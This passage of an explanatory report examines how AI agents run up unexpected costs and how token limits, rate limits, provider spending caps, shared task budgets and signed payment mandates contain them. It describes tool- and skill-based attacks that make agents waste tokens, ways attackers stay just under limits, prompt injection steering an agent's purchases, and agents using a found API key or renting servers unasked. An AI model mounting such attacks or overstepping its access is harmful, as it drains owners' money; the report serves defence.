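|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.31 times | 1.36 times | 80% | 62% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.42 times | 1.24 times | 92% | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.15 times | 1.39 times | 92% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.01 times | 1.34 times | 88% | 64% |

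The limit removed most of the extra spending, but it also lowered the agents' task completion rates by 18 to 44 percentage points. It still saved money overall. Even GLM-5, whose completion rate fell most, used about 2.6 times a normal run's tokens per completed task, compared with 5.9 times without the limit.

Zheng and Chen conclude that a token limit can't separate malicious work from useful work. Their test supports this only for agents under attack, because they didn't apply the limit to agents using the original skills. Those agents might have completed nearly all their tasks under a limit of twice their normal output. To set such a limit, an owner would also need to know the normal output for each task, which is difficult if the tasks keep changing.

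Zhang and colleagues propose a more detailed defence. Before each model call, the program that runs the agent checks how much text it is about to send, how much the text has grown since the last call, how many tool calls the agent has made and how much the session has cost. The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, moderate and relaxed limits on these measures, and all three versions stopped every attack. Of 25 live attacks, the limits stopped 23, and the provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large.

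An attacker who knows the limits could try to stay just below them. The researchers built seven such cases, and the most expensive reached 10.5 cents before the moderate version stopped it. The total went slightly over that version's 10-cent limit because the program adds up the cost after each call. Such limits apply per session, so an attacker who reaches a thousand sessions could still waste about $100.

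The moderate limits also interfered with ordinary work. The check on sudden growth raised only two false alarms in 1,050 normal sessions, but a fixed limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers applied that limit only to sessions whose history was growing quickly, it interrupted none of those tasks, though the spending limit still stopped seven.

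Many real agents would exceed these limits without any attack. The moderate version allows 50,000 input tokens per session, but an ordinary OpenClaw request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 60,593 in tests by Dong and colleagues. A 10-cent limit would end a session after one 48-cent request to Fable 5.2. Owners of such agents would have to set much higher limits, and each attack could then waste more before the program stopped it.

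A spending limit that is slightly too low can raise the cost per completed task. In another test, an agent attempted 24 ordinary tasks with a fixed limit of 10 cents each. It completed 13, and nine of the others hit the limit after finishing nine of their ten steps. When the limit could rise to as much as 16 cents once the program had verified the agent's progress, the agent completed 22. Including spending on unfinished tasks, each completed task cost 18 cents with the fixed limit and 12 cents with the flexible one. The researchers acknowledge that the higher limit, rather than the check on progress, may explain the improvement.

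Shortening the agent's history reduces the cost without stopping the agent. In a test with models from two providers, it cost 21% to 36% more to keep every old tool result in full than to delete or summarise them. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, the agent completed only 2 with each provider when those results were deleted. With short factual summaries, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as with the full history. The program wrote these summaries by fixed rules, without paying for another model call. Such rules may be harder to write for a large programming task, where it isn't clear in advance which details the agent will need.

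Few developers of MCP tools have built in such limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects, mostly MCP servers, and found at least one relevant safeguard in 17. Only one project limited cost. This may be weak evidence of how well agents are protected, because the researchers argue that the program running the agent should enforce the limits. The maintainers of MCP's Python software said the same when the researchers reported the problem.

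### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of the four papers with cost figures describes an attack of this kind on a real victim. Zhang and colleagues say they did not estimate how common such attacks are or what would motivate an attacker. OWASP links to a report on an incident at Sourcegraph, which makes programming tools, but in that case someone changed API limits rather than using a tool to mislead an agent.

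In the closest documented case, DN42 volunteers tried to waste an operator's money, mainly through ordinary conversation rather than a misleading tool.

Criminals have shown more interest in LLMjacking, perhaps because they can resell access through a stolen key, while wasting a victim's tokens usually earns them nothing. Someone might still waste tokens to harm a competitor or take revenge. A company that charges for each use of its tool would profit directly if agents called it more often than necessary. Zhang and colleagues also mention LeechHijack, an experimental attack in which a tool gets the victim's agent to do unauthorised work. An attacker could use it to get useful work done at the victim's expense.

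The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried this. A stolen key can produce a bill hundreds of times larger than normal, which the owner is likely to investigate. An altered skill that makes a task cost four times as much but still produces the right answer gives the owner much less reason to investigate.

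## How rate limits and spending caps work, and why they overshoot

Owners can also rely on rate limits and spending caps enforced by the companies that sell them model access and cloud computing, but both can allow more usage than owners expect.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket. The tokens in the name are permits to send a request, not units of text. The bucket holds up to B permits and gains r new ones each second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and Anthropic refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

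Over t seconds, an account can use the permits that were already in the bucket (at most B) and those that arrive in the meantime (at most rt):

requests admitted in time t ≤ B + rt

Suppose a provider advertises 60 requests per minute and uses a bucket that holds 60 permits and gains one per second. An agent that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and another 60 over the next minute, for a total of 120, twice the advertised rate. Over an hour it can send 3,660 requests, less than 2% above that rate.

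A smaller bucket allows smaller bursts. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests per minute as one per second. A bucket that holds a single permit and refills once per second would admit at most 61 requests in the first minute. But the provider would refuse the second of two requests sent together, even if the agent had been idle all day.

A provider could instead count requests and reset the count every minute. An agent could then send 60 requests just before the reset and 60 just after it, for a total of 120 within about two seconds. The 60-permit bucket would admit at most 62 in that time.

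OpenAI, like Anthropic, also limits how quickly an account's use can grow. It advises customers who have reached a million input tokens (units of text) per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic takes about two and a half hours to reach 40 million tokens per minute, the limit for the GPT-6 Astra model on OpenAI's highest standard tier.

### Why a limit on requests doesn't limit the bill

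On its lowest paid tier, OpenAI allows 5,000 requests per minute each to GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Sol costs 20 times as much per token. If each request has 150 input tokens and 50 output tokens, an agent using its full allowance spends $240 an hour on Sol or $12 on Luna.

Requests to the same model also vary in size. Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 requests per minute to Claude Fable 5.2. If each had 50,000 input tokens and cost 48 cents, the total would be $1,920 a minute. A separate limit of 500,000 input tokens per minute allows only ten such requests, which cost $4.80.

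Limits on text work like limits on requests, except that a long request uses up many permits. However, nobody knows how long the model's answer will be until it is finished. Anthropic estimates the input when a request starts, corrects that estimate during the request, and counts output as the model writes it. OpenAI counts either its estimate of the request's size or the longest answer the customer has allowed, whichever is larger.

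Even Anthropic's text limit controls cost only loosely, because cached input doesn't count towards it. If 98% of an agent's input comes from the cache, the agent can send 25 million tokens per minute under a limit of 500,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, the 500,000 counted tokens cost $4 and the 24.5 million cached tokens cost $4.90.

### Counting charges after the fact

A spending cap deals with money directly. The provider can enforce one by adding up an account's charges and refusing new calls once the total reaches the cap. But it can't price a call until the model has finished, and it then has to add the charge to the account's total. The account can keep spending in the meantime:

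overshoot ≈ rate of spending × reporting delay + cost of calls under way

Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced Google's first spending caps for individual Gemini projects on 16 March. They wrote that the caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that customers must pay for any spending over the cap during that time. AWS's delays are much longer because it updates budget information at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, from billing data that can be a day old.

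The table applies these delays to three rates of spending and ignores calls under way.

| Case | Rate per hour | Overshoot in 10 minutes | Overshoot in 12 hours | Overshoot in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $272 | $45 | $3,264 | $6,528 |
| Theft from the Mexican firm | $1,715 | $286 | $20,580 | $41,160 |
| Highest estimate for Jet Night | $125,000 | $20,833 | $1.5 million | $3 million |

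The largest figures are hypothetical, since Jet Night's victim was charged just under $1 million in total.

The overshoot doesn't depend on the size of the cap. With a ten-minute delay, the thieves who stole from the Mexican firm would have overshot a $10 cap and a $10,000 cap by the same $286. A small cap can therefore be exceeded by a huge percentage and still be very useful. If the firm had been able to set a $500 cap with that delay, the thieves would have reached it in about 17 minutes and spent roughly $786, less than 1% of what they actually spent.

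A rate limit reduces the overshoot by restricting how much an account can spend during the delay. At the maximum rates calculated earlier for Fable 5.2, an account could spend up to $80 during a ten-minute delay on Anthropic's Start tier and up to $640 on its Scale tier.

In *Feature Request*, a developer on Google's forum objects that ten minutes is long enough to run up thousands of dollars in charges. This is plausible for very large accounts. OpenAI's highest standard tier would let a customer send GPT-6 Astra $4,000 worth of input in ten minutes, compared with $100 on the lowest paid tier.

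Calls already in progress usually add less, but they can matter if there are many or they run for a long time. A hundred sub-agents, each with a 48-cent call in progress, would add $48. Google's *Billing* warns that agent sessions and batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests together, can exceed a project's cap. A batch of 10,000 requests at 10 cents each could add $1,000.

### Reserving the money first

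A provider can avoid most of the overshoot by setting money aside before each call. It calculates the most that the call could cost and accepts the call only if:

charges so far + money already reserved + maximum cost of this call ≤ cap

The provider then reserves the maximum cost, runs the model, charges the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

Suppose an account has spent $9.20 of its $10 cap, and an agent wants to send 50,000 input tokens to Fable 5.2. The input costs 40 cents. If the agent allows an answer of up to 20,000 tokens, the output could cost another 80 cents. The maximum is $1.20, which is more than the 80 cents left, so the provider refuses the call. If the agent allows only 5,000 tokens of output, the maximum is 60 cents and the provider accepts. If the answer is 2,000 tokens long, the provider charges 48 cents and releases the other 12 cents it had reserved.

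The account could also have afforded the first call if the answer had been that short. Reservation prevents overspending, but it sometimes rejects calls that would have fit within the cap. It rejects more of them when customers set the maximum answer length much higher than they need.

The provider also has to calculate the maximum correctly. A reservation based on the ordinary input price could be too small, because storing input in a cache can cost more than sending it normally. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to write to GPT-6.1 Sol's cache, compared with $2 for ordinary input. If a model can run web searches for a separate fee, the provider also needs to limit the number of searches.

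Rented servers are harder to handle this way because the rental has no set end. The provider could reserve an hour's rent at a time, but it would have to shut the server down when the money ran out, and the customer might lose work or data.

### Several agents, one balance

Reservation works only if the provider checks the balance and reserves the money in a single step. Suppose an account has 50 cents left, and 20 sub-agents each try to make a 48-cent call. If the provider checks the balance for all 20 calls before reserving money for any of them, it approves them all. Together they cost $9.60, which is $9.10 more than the account had.

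Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing. For n agents that each make a call costing c when the account has m left:

overshoot = n × c − m

A thousand sub-agents would overshoot by $479.50. A budget that the owner builds into an agent's program can fail in the same way, even if every sub-agent follows the rule.

If the system checks the balance and reserves the money in one indivisible step, the first sub-agent reserves 48 cents, leaving only 2 cents for the other 19. But the system then has to check the same up-to-date balance for every call, which can slow down a service that runs on many machines, so providers may prefer to accept a small overshoot. OpenAI says its system can process some extra use while the update that an account has reached its limit is still spreading through the system.

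### Google's two kinds of cap

Google offers one cap in AI Studio and another in its general cloud billing system. The AI Studio cap, which Stephen and Babar announced, limits a project's monthly spending on Gemini. Before that, according to PPC Land (2026), developers could not set a monthly dollar limit on Gemini.

Google also introduced monthly caps for whole billing accounts, which rise as customers spend more. The cap is $250 in the lowest paid tier and $2,000 in the next. Customers who have paid $1,000 in total, and made their first payment at least 30 days ago, move to a tier where caps range from $20,000 to more than $100,000.

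A firm that normally paid $180 a month, like the one in Mexico, would qualify for the top tier after six months. Google's automatic cap would therefore at best have stopped the $82,314 theft at around $20,000, and might not have stopped it at all. A firm of that size needs to set a lower cap itself.

Google Cloud opened the second kind of cap to public testing in July. *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that the cap covers one service in one project and, for AI services, is meant to take effect within minutes. To act that quickly, Google Cloud uses rough cost estimates instead of waiting for final billing data. The estimates leave out discounts, so a customer who pays less than the list price may reach the cap early.

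This cap has some surprising gaps:

- If the owner lifts the cap to restore service, it won't stop spending again that month unless the owner also raises the amount.
- If the owner moves the project to another billing account, Google deletes the cap.
- Customers who buy through a reseller can't use it, so it would not have been available to the owner of the 2018 Maps key.

It covers Gemini, Google's Agent Platform and two products for running programs on demand, but not ordinary rented servers. So an agent that made the DN42 agent's mistake on Google's cloud could keep renting machines.

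### AWS budgets

AWS lets customers attach an automatic action to a budget, such as applying a policy that blocks further use. InfoQ's article points out that the action relies on the same late billing data as the alerts. The thieves who used the three-person agency's keys spent $14,000 in a day, or about $583 an hour. At that rate, a 12-hour delay in the data could have let them spend about $7,000 after passing the limit. With a full day's delay, they could have spent the entire $14,000 before AWS reacted.

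AWS budgets cover a period, such as a day, a month or the length of a project, so they don't directly limit a single run of an agent. A daily budget comes closest, but if ten agents share an account, the budget can't show which one is overspending unless the owner separates their costs.

### How OpenAI's hard caps disappeared and returned

In May 2024, OpenAI let customers set a monthly cap for each project and promised that requests beyond the cap "will be rejected", according to Willison's blog post *OpenAI*. The company later turned these caps into alerts.

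One user noticed the change while looking at something else and started a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*. In *Project limits not being respected*, another user set a $1 limit on a test project and could keep making calls after passing it. The user reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the limits now only triggered notifications and that the documentation was wrong.

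Reports differ on when OpenAI removed the limits. In October 2025, ea016 wrote in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings* that OpenAI had removed them a few months earlier. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one user says caps had not worked for about a year, and another replies that theirs had worked until five days before. OpenAI may have changed different accounts at different times.

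The removal is well supported, because OpenAI changed its own description. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* says that requests over the budget "will continue to be processed without interruption". PPC Land was therefore probably wrong to write in March 2026 that OpenAI's budget caps stopped access.

On 22 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "added" hard spending limits for organisations and projects, without mentioning the earlier ones. Unless customers turn on the "Enforce a hard limit" setting, the amount they enter still only triggers an alert.

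OpenAI also assigns every customer a monthly maximum, which can be far above normal use. In *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, a customer who usually spent about $200 a month describes how a former developer abused one of the company's keys. The customer's assigned maximum was $200,000, and the customer could not set a lower hard cap.

Under the tiers that OpenAI introduced in October 2026, a customer automatically reaches the $200,000 maximum after buying $500 of credit in total. OpenAI's rule contains no explicit exception for automatic credit purchases. If they count towards the total, a thief could raise the victim's maximum just by spending.

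### Anthropic's caps and the default workspace

When an organisation reaches the monthly spending cap for its tier, Anthropic refuses further requests until the start of the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. Customers can also set their own lower limit for the whole organisation or for one workspace.

A limit on the default workspace may not count or stop Anthropic's Managed Agents, which run on the company's own systems, or some use of Claude Code. An owner can restrict these agents by setting a limit for the whole organisation, which does cover them, or by running them in another workspace.

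| Provider | What the customer can limit | What happens at the limit | Published delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI Studio | Gemini in one project | Gemini stops | About 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud | One eligible service in one project | New use stops until someone lifts the cap | Minutes for AI services |
| AWS | Costs over a chosen period | An alert or automatic action | Up to about a day |
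| OpenAI | An organisation or project | Requests fail if the hard limit is on | Not instant, but no figure |
| Anthropic | An organisation or workspace | Requests fail | No figure |
| Mistral | A workspace | Requests fail | No figure |

Mistral, a French AI company, describes its cap in Mistral's *Usage limits*.

### Prepaid credit and automatic top-ups

Prepaid credit doesn't strictly limit spending to the amount a customer has paid. In *Feature Request*, a developer asked Google to copy the prepaid systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, and to refuse requests the instant the balance reached zero. But OpenAI's system doesn't stop requests instantly, and its *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns customers not to treat the balance as an "instantaneous spending cutoff". Google now offers prepaid credit, and its balances can also become negative.

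An OpenAI customer says an agent ran up $563.88 of excess charges on an account with $5 of credit. In *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, the customer quotes support staff as saying that credit does "not always function as an immediate hard stop". An agent making one 48-cent call a minute would need almost 20 hours to spend that much, so either this agent was spending much faster or OpenAI took a long time to stop it.

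The customer's records show 23 million tokens used after the credit ran out, so the charge averaged about $24.50 per million. That is high for an agent, because agents usually use far more input tokens than output tokens, and input tokens are cheaper. The customer doesn't name the model, so the charge could be correct for an expensive one.

OpenAI deducts a negative balance from the customer's next credit purchase, so this customer would have to buy more than $563.88 of credit before having any to spend.

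Automatic top-ups remove much of the protection that prepaid credit offers. OpenAI turns them on by default when a customer sets up billing. Google recommends them to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's customers set them up separately, as Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* explains. With top-ups on, the most an account can lose in a month is approximately:

starting balance + automatic top-ups + overshoot

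OpenAI and Google both let customers limit the monthly total of automatic top-ups. OpenAI stresses that the limit restricts purchases, not use. A customer with $300 in credit and a $600 top-up limit can spend $900, or more if someone also buys credit manually.

### Caps that fail in both directions

dev112, whose Codex agent used a key it found, had a $600 spending limit but a July total of $812.47. The spending happened on 19 July, three days before OpenAI introduced its new hard limits, so the $600 setting was almost certainly only an alert. According to *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, dev112 had also limited automatic top-ups to $600 a month. The account could have passed $600 without breaking that limit if it had credit left from June or if someone bought more by hand.

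Reporting delay is a less convincing explanation for a case at Google. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, David describes a project with a €600 cap that reached €1,006.55. He reports that spending rose suddenly by €409.29 on 30 and 31 May 2026. If that was all the spending on those days, the project had used €597.26 beforehand, less than €3 below its cap.

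Google's cap should therefore have blocked almost all of the rise after the first ten minutes or so. To overshoot by €406.55 in ten minutes, the project would have had to spend about €2,400 an hour. If the spending was spread evenly over the two days, ten minutes would have added less than €1.50. Unless the spending came in one short burst or from long jobs already under way, the cap took much longer than ten minutes to work. David asked Google for an explanation, but his post doesn't include one.

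A cap can also block requests before an account reaches it. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reports that Google refused requests for about 15 hours even though the project had spent only ¥9,089, or 45% of its cap. The user had set the cap more than an hour before writing the post. Google's system may still have been applying an older, lower cap.

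A similar post on OpenAI's forum, *Says hard limit reached despite not being at budget limit*, describes an app that was down for two days although its owner had credit and was under budget. The owner moved most of its requests to OpenRouter to get it working again.

These individual complaints aren't evidence of how often caps fail, because people rarely post about a cap that works. They are still a reason for an owner to test a cap before relying on it, as the user with the $1 project did for about a dollar.

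### The case against hard caps

OpenAI warns that a hard limit can interrupt "production traffic", meaning requests from a service that customers are using. If a company's chatbot reaches its monthly cap on the 20th, it may be unavailable until someone raises the cap or the next month begins. With Google Cloud's cap, someone has to lift the cap even after a new month begins, and full service can then take up to an hour to return.

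Billing errors can cause the same kind of outage. On 26 February 2025, a faulty script moved some of OpenAI's customers from monthly billing to prepaid credit. For about two hours, OpenAI refused some of these customers' requests because the customers appeared to have exceeded their quota. In another incident, which lasted about 12 hours, OpenAI deducted some charges twice, making balances negative and blocking customers who still had money.

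A spending cap can also cause harm when the charges are wrong. In August 2025, a billing error led Google to charge some Gemini users for images they had never generated, and one developer reported more than $70,000 in charges. A cap would probably have limited the damage, as PPC Land argues, but it would also have shut down working services. Google promised to refund the charges, so for some businesses an outage might have been worse than the bill.

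The better choice depends on what an hour of service is worth. If a cap wrongly shuts down a service that earns $50 an hour and nobody notices for a 63-hour weekend, the owner loses $3,150. A theft at the Mexican firm's rate would cost $108,045 over the same weekend, as much as about 34 wrongful shutdowns. If the service earns $5,000 an hour, a single shutdown costs $315,000, and the owner may reasonably prefer an alert that wakes somebody up.

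A company can put experimental agents in a project with a low hard cap and use a much higher cap, or only alerts, for the service its customers use. A single cap for the whole organisation is riskier because one faulty agent can use up the money that every other project needs. Google's prepaid credit has the same problem, because when the balance reaches zero, every key in every project linked to that billing account stops working.

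Attackers could also use up a cap on purpose, which turns a denial-of-wallet attack back into a denial-of-service attack. If a public chatbot has a monthly cap of $1,000, an attacker who makes it spend $1,715 an hour can shut it down in 35 minutes. If that happens on the first day of the month, the chatbot could be unavailable for weeks. This is a sound objection to caps in theory, but the outages described here appear to have come from mistakes, not attacks.

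One participant in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* wanted daily limits. A limit of $33 a day, for example, would let the chatbot resume the next morning. But the attacker could resume too, and a ten-minute delay in enforcing the limit would let through another $286 each day. Over 30 days, the owner could lose about $9,570, compared with $1,286 under the $1,000 monthly cap. Using both caps would stop the losses on the fourth day, but the chatbot would then be unavailable for the rest of the month.

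## Proposals for what an agent may spend by default

Developers and payment companies have also proposed limits that apply to a single task or purchase instead of a whole account. Some cap only the amount, while others also restrict what the agent may buy.

### One budget for a task and its sub-agents

OpenAI added a task budget to Codex in June 2026. The user sets a number of tokens for one session, and the main agent and all its sub-agents draw on that single total, as Vaughan explains in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*. After each reply from the model, Codex makes a deduction:

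deduction = output tokens × output weight + new input tokens × input weight

The weights account for differences in price. GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, so suitable weights are 1 for output and 0.2 for input. A budget of 200,000 weighted tokens is then worth $10.

Setting the weights explicitly is safer for anyone who wants a dollar limit, because sources disagree about the default input weight. Vaughan gives it as 0.1, but the OpenAI developer rka-oai (2026) gives it as 1.0 in *Add rollout token budget configuration*. An agent that only read new text would reach the 200,000 limit after spending $20 with the first weight and $2 with the second. The budget also seems not to count cached input, because the tests rka-oai lists in *Add shared rollout token budgets* cover only output and non-cached input. In the earlier 100-step example, cached input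 accounted for $1.98 of the $3.58 cost.

Suppose a user expects a task to cost $4 and sets a $10 budget. The main agent starts three sub-agents, and each of the four agents should need about $1. One sub-agent runs into a difficult bug and needs $3.40 instead. The task costs $6.40 and finishes within the budget.

Separate allowances would have stopped it. If the user divides the $10 equally, each agent gets $2.50. The sub-agent with the difficult bug runs out before it finishes, while the other three have $4.50 left between them that it can't use. If the user instead gives each agent $10, the four could spend $40. A fixed allowance for each sub-agent doesn't limit the total if agents can keep starting new ones. At $2.50 each, the 826 tasks that one Codex user reported could have cost $2,065.

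Suppose one sub-agent gets stuck in a loop of 60-cent calls after the other agents have spent $3 between them. Its twelfth call takes the total to $10.20, and Codex stops it. The main agent also has to stop the next time Codex records its use of the model.

Spending can exceed the limit by more when several agents work at once. *Abort turns when rollout budgets expire* (rka-oai, 2026) calls the limit "a soft boundary" because Codex lets each agent's pending reply finish. If four agents each had a 60-cent call in progress when the budget had one cent left, they would overspend by $2.39.

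The user may then have two finished pieces of work and no agent with money left to combine them. To try to prevent this, Codex sends the agents reminders as the budget runs down. An agent could respond by saving its progress, but nothing forces it to. Vaughan reports that, as of September, Codex did not show the remaining balance to the user, the only person who can decide whether to spend more on the task. Codex could also reserve the last dollar so that the main agent can save the work and explain what remains.

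*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives some evidence that shared budgets need careful programming. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, drawn from 21 open-source projects, along with 47 related requests and design gaps. Eleven of the 110 entries involved sub-agents. In his tests, sub-agents that shared a budget without coordinating their checks overspent in all 30 runs. They did not overspend in any run when they used a counter that only one sub-agent could change at a time.

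Khan's own software reserves money before each call, which avoids Codex's overshoot but can leave part of the budget unused. Its default method reserved a median of 2.5 times a call's actual cost. At that ratio, it would refuse a 60-cent call once less than $1.50 remained.

Khan searched for projects with budget problems, so his catalogue can't show how common they are. The largest loss he found was about $2,150, far less than many of the thefts.

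A task budget covers only the model calls that the agent's own program makes. Codex's budget would not have counted the calls that dev112's scripts made with the app's key, or the servers that the DN42 agent rented.

### Signed permission to buy

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) limits what an agent may buy as well as how much it may pay. Google announced it in September 2025 and later contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2 records the user's permission in a mandate, which is digitally signed so that any later change can be detected.

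Each purchase has a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the amount, the payee and the card. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent has permission for one hour to buy one pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9, from one merchant, for no more than $200.

If the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it. The user then approves that exact cart on a screen that no AI model controls. A user who will be away signs an "open" mandate in advance that sets the limits and identifies the agent's signing key. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase. In the sample, the agent signs one for trainers costing $199.

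AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires several companies to check the mandates. The merchant verifies the signatures, confirms that the checkout mandate refers to the cart it signed, and checks the cart against the user's limits. The user's wallet, or whichever company supplies the card details, checks the payment mandate before releasing those details. Finally, the merchant's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this purchase. Ordinary code must perform all these checks, so an agent can't use persuasion to exceed a $200 limit.

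A user can also let the agent buy repeatedly within a total budget:

this payment + earlier payments ≤ budget

Somebody has to keep that running total up to date. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to sign overlapping purchases under one mandate, and payment companies may reject such purchases but don't have to. If the software failed and the companies didn't check, an agent whose $200 mandate named three merchants could spend $200 at each of them at once, for a total of $600.

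The documentation also defines the maximum payment in whole cents but gives "100.50" as an example, evidently meaning dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

AP2 cannot make the agent choose well within its limits. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, where text that an agent reads tricks it into doing what an attacker wants. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) showed that a merchant's product description could steer an agent towards a more expensive item. The signatures remained valid because the agent had chosen that item. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that valid signatures don't prove that a purchase matches what the user wanted. The researchers could find no complete public AP2 system to test and built their own,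 so there is little evidence of how mandates work for real customers.

A mandate may also contain no limits. Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for shopping with the user present leaves the list of limits empty, and that AP2's software accepts an empty list. The user still approves the final cart, which reduces the risk, but a developer who adapted the sample for unattended shopping would need to add limits.

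Mandates suit purchases whose price both sides know in advance, which is not the case for model calls and rented servers. An agent could use a mandate to buy $10 of prepaid credit, but whether it stayed within that amount would depend on how well the provider enforced the balance. dev112's scripts and the DN42 agent did not need to buy anything, because they already had keys to accounts that would be billed later. AP2 would have protected those users only if their agents had had no other way to pay.

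### Approving a sum instead of each step

One participant in dev112's discussion suggested approving a fixed amount, to avoid another warning that people click through. dev112 agreed, writing in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, "I don't mind an agent spending money; I mind it deciding to."

Approving "up to $20 for this task" once would replace about 41 separate prompts for 48-cent calls. People seem to be bad at answering that many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run commands and make other changes. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

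Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The results are striking, but Anthropic was promoting an alternative, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would do them little harm. People who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, which could explain part of the fall. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because 83% of testers approved the command even near the start.

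Part of the problem is that approval prompts often leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup program, for example, shows the program's name but not what its code will do. dev112 would have had the same difficulty with a request to run "run_video.py", because the name doesn't show that the script will use a paid API, while a request to spend $20 is much easier to judge.

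People may also pay more attention when they decide about a whole task. Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They appear to read the plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

Setting permissions in advance is not always safer than approving actions as they come up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules for an agent beforehand with people who answered prompts as it worked. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompts did, but only 16 participants wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Across the whole study, participants who relied on prompts approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw, a far better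 result than that of Anthropic's testers.

This result may not apply to budgets, because a spending limit is simpler to write than a rule about which actions are acceptable. It does suggest that a user who approves $20 should also say what the money is for.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that asking a person to review more actions can make an agent less safe, because each request uses some of that person's attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. A fixed budget would suit these users, because the agent could make small purchases without asking and the user could still step in.

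Developers should be cautious about letting software raise an agent's budget based on past approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Someone who has approved $20 ten times may have stopped reading the requests and would not necessarily agree to $50.

dev112 suggested that providers enforce an approved sum by offering a budget for each key, so that the key stops working when the money runs out.

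### No cap, or a low one

The dispute is over whether an agent should have a spending cap when the user hasn't set one. One approach is to start every agent with a low hard cap that the user can raise, and the other is to set no cap until the user asks for one.

Codex's task budget follows the second approach, because it is off until the user turns it on. Yet the people who most need a limit may not know that agents can overspend, and they won't look for a setting to prevent it. Experienced engineers dread checking their usage after leaving Codex running overnight, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Rollout Token Budgets*, but a beginner may not think to check.

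A default cap that is too low stops the agent, and the user finds out as soon as they look at the task, but without a default cap, the user may not notice the lack of a limit until the bill arrives.

The main objection to a low cap is that it interrupts useful work, including services that customers depend on. A new user may also blame the product when an agent stops halfway through its first large task. No single figure suits everyone, since $10 is more than enough to fix a small bug but too little for an agent that reviews a large company's code.

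People often keep a default they haven't thought about. Madrian and Shea found in 2001 that far more employees of an American company joined its retirement plan when the company enrolled them automatically, and many kept the contribution rate it had chosen. Something similar can happen with agents. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user ran about 360 sub-agents from an old session, and his wife ran about 350 from a new one. His used 2.6 times as many tokens because Codex gives each sub-agent its parent's full history by default. He discovered the setting only after almost using up his allowance.

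People change defaults that keep interrupting them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. If a spending cap stopped ordinary tasks every day, many users would probably raise it so high that it no longer protected them.

A default cap should therefore be high enough that most tasks never reach it. It saves money overall if:

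chance of a runaway task × loss prevented > chance of stopping a sound task × cost of stopping it

If the cap wrongly stops 2% of tasks and each stop costs $5 of the user's time, the cap costs an average of 10 cents per task. If a runaway agent would otherwise waste $450, the cap pays for itself by preventing one such loss in every 4,500 tasks. For an unattended service where a stop costs $5,000, the same cap would cost $100 per task, so the owner would be right to refuse it.

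The best default therefore depends on the customer. A new individual account could start with a low hard cap, and an established business could start with alerts and choose its own cap. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it changed how Claude Code handles permissions by default, switching individual and small-team plans in August 2026 but giving large organisations more time to review the change.

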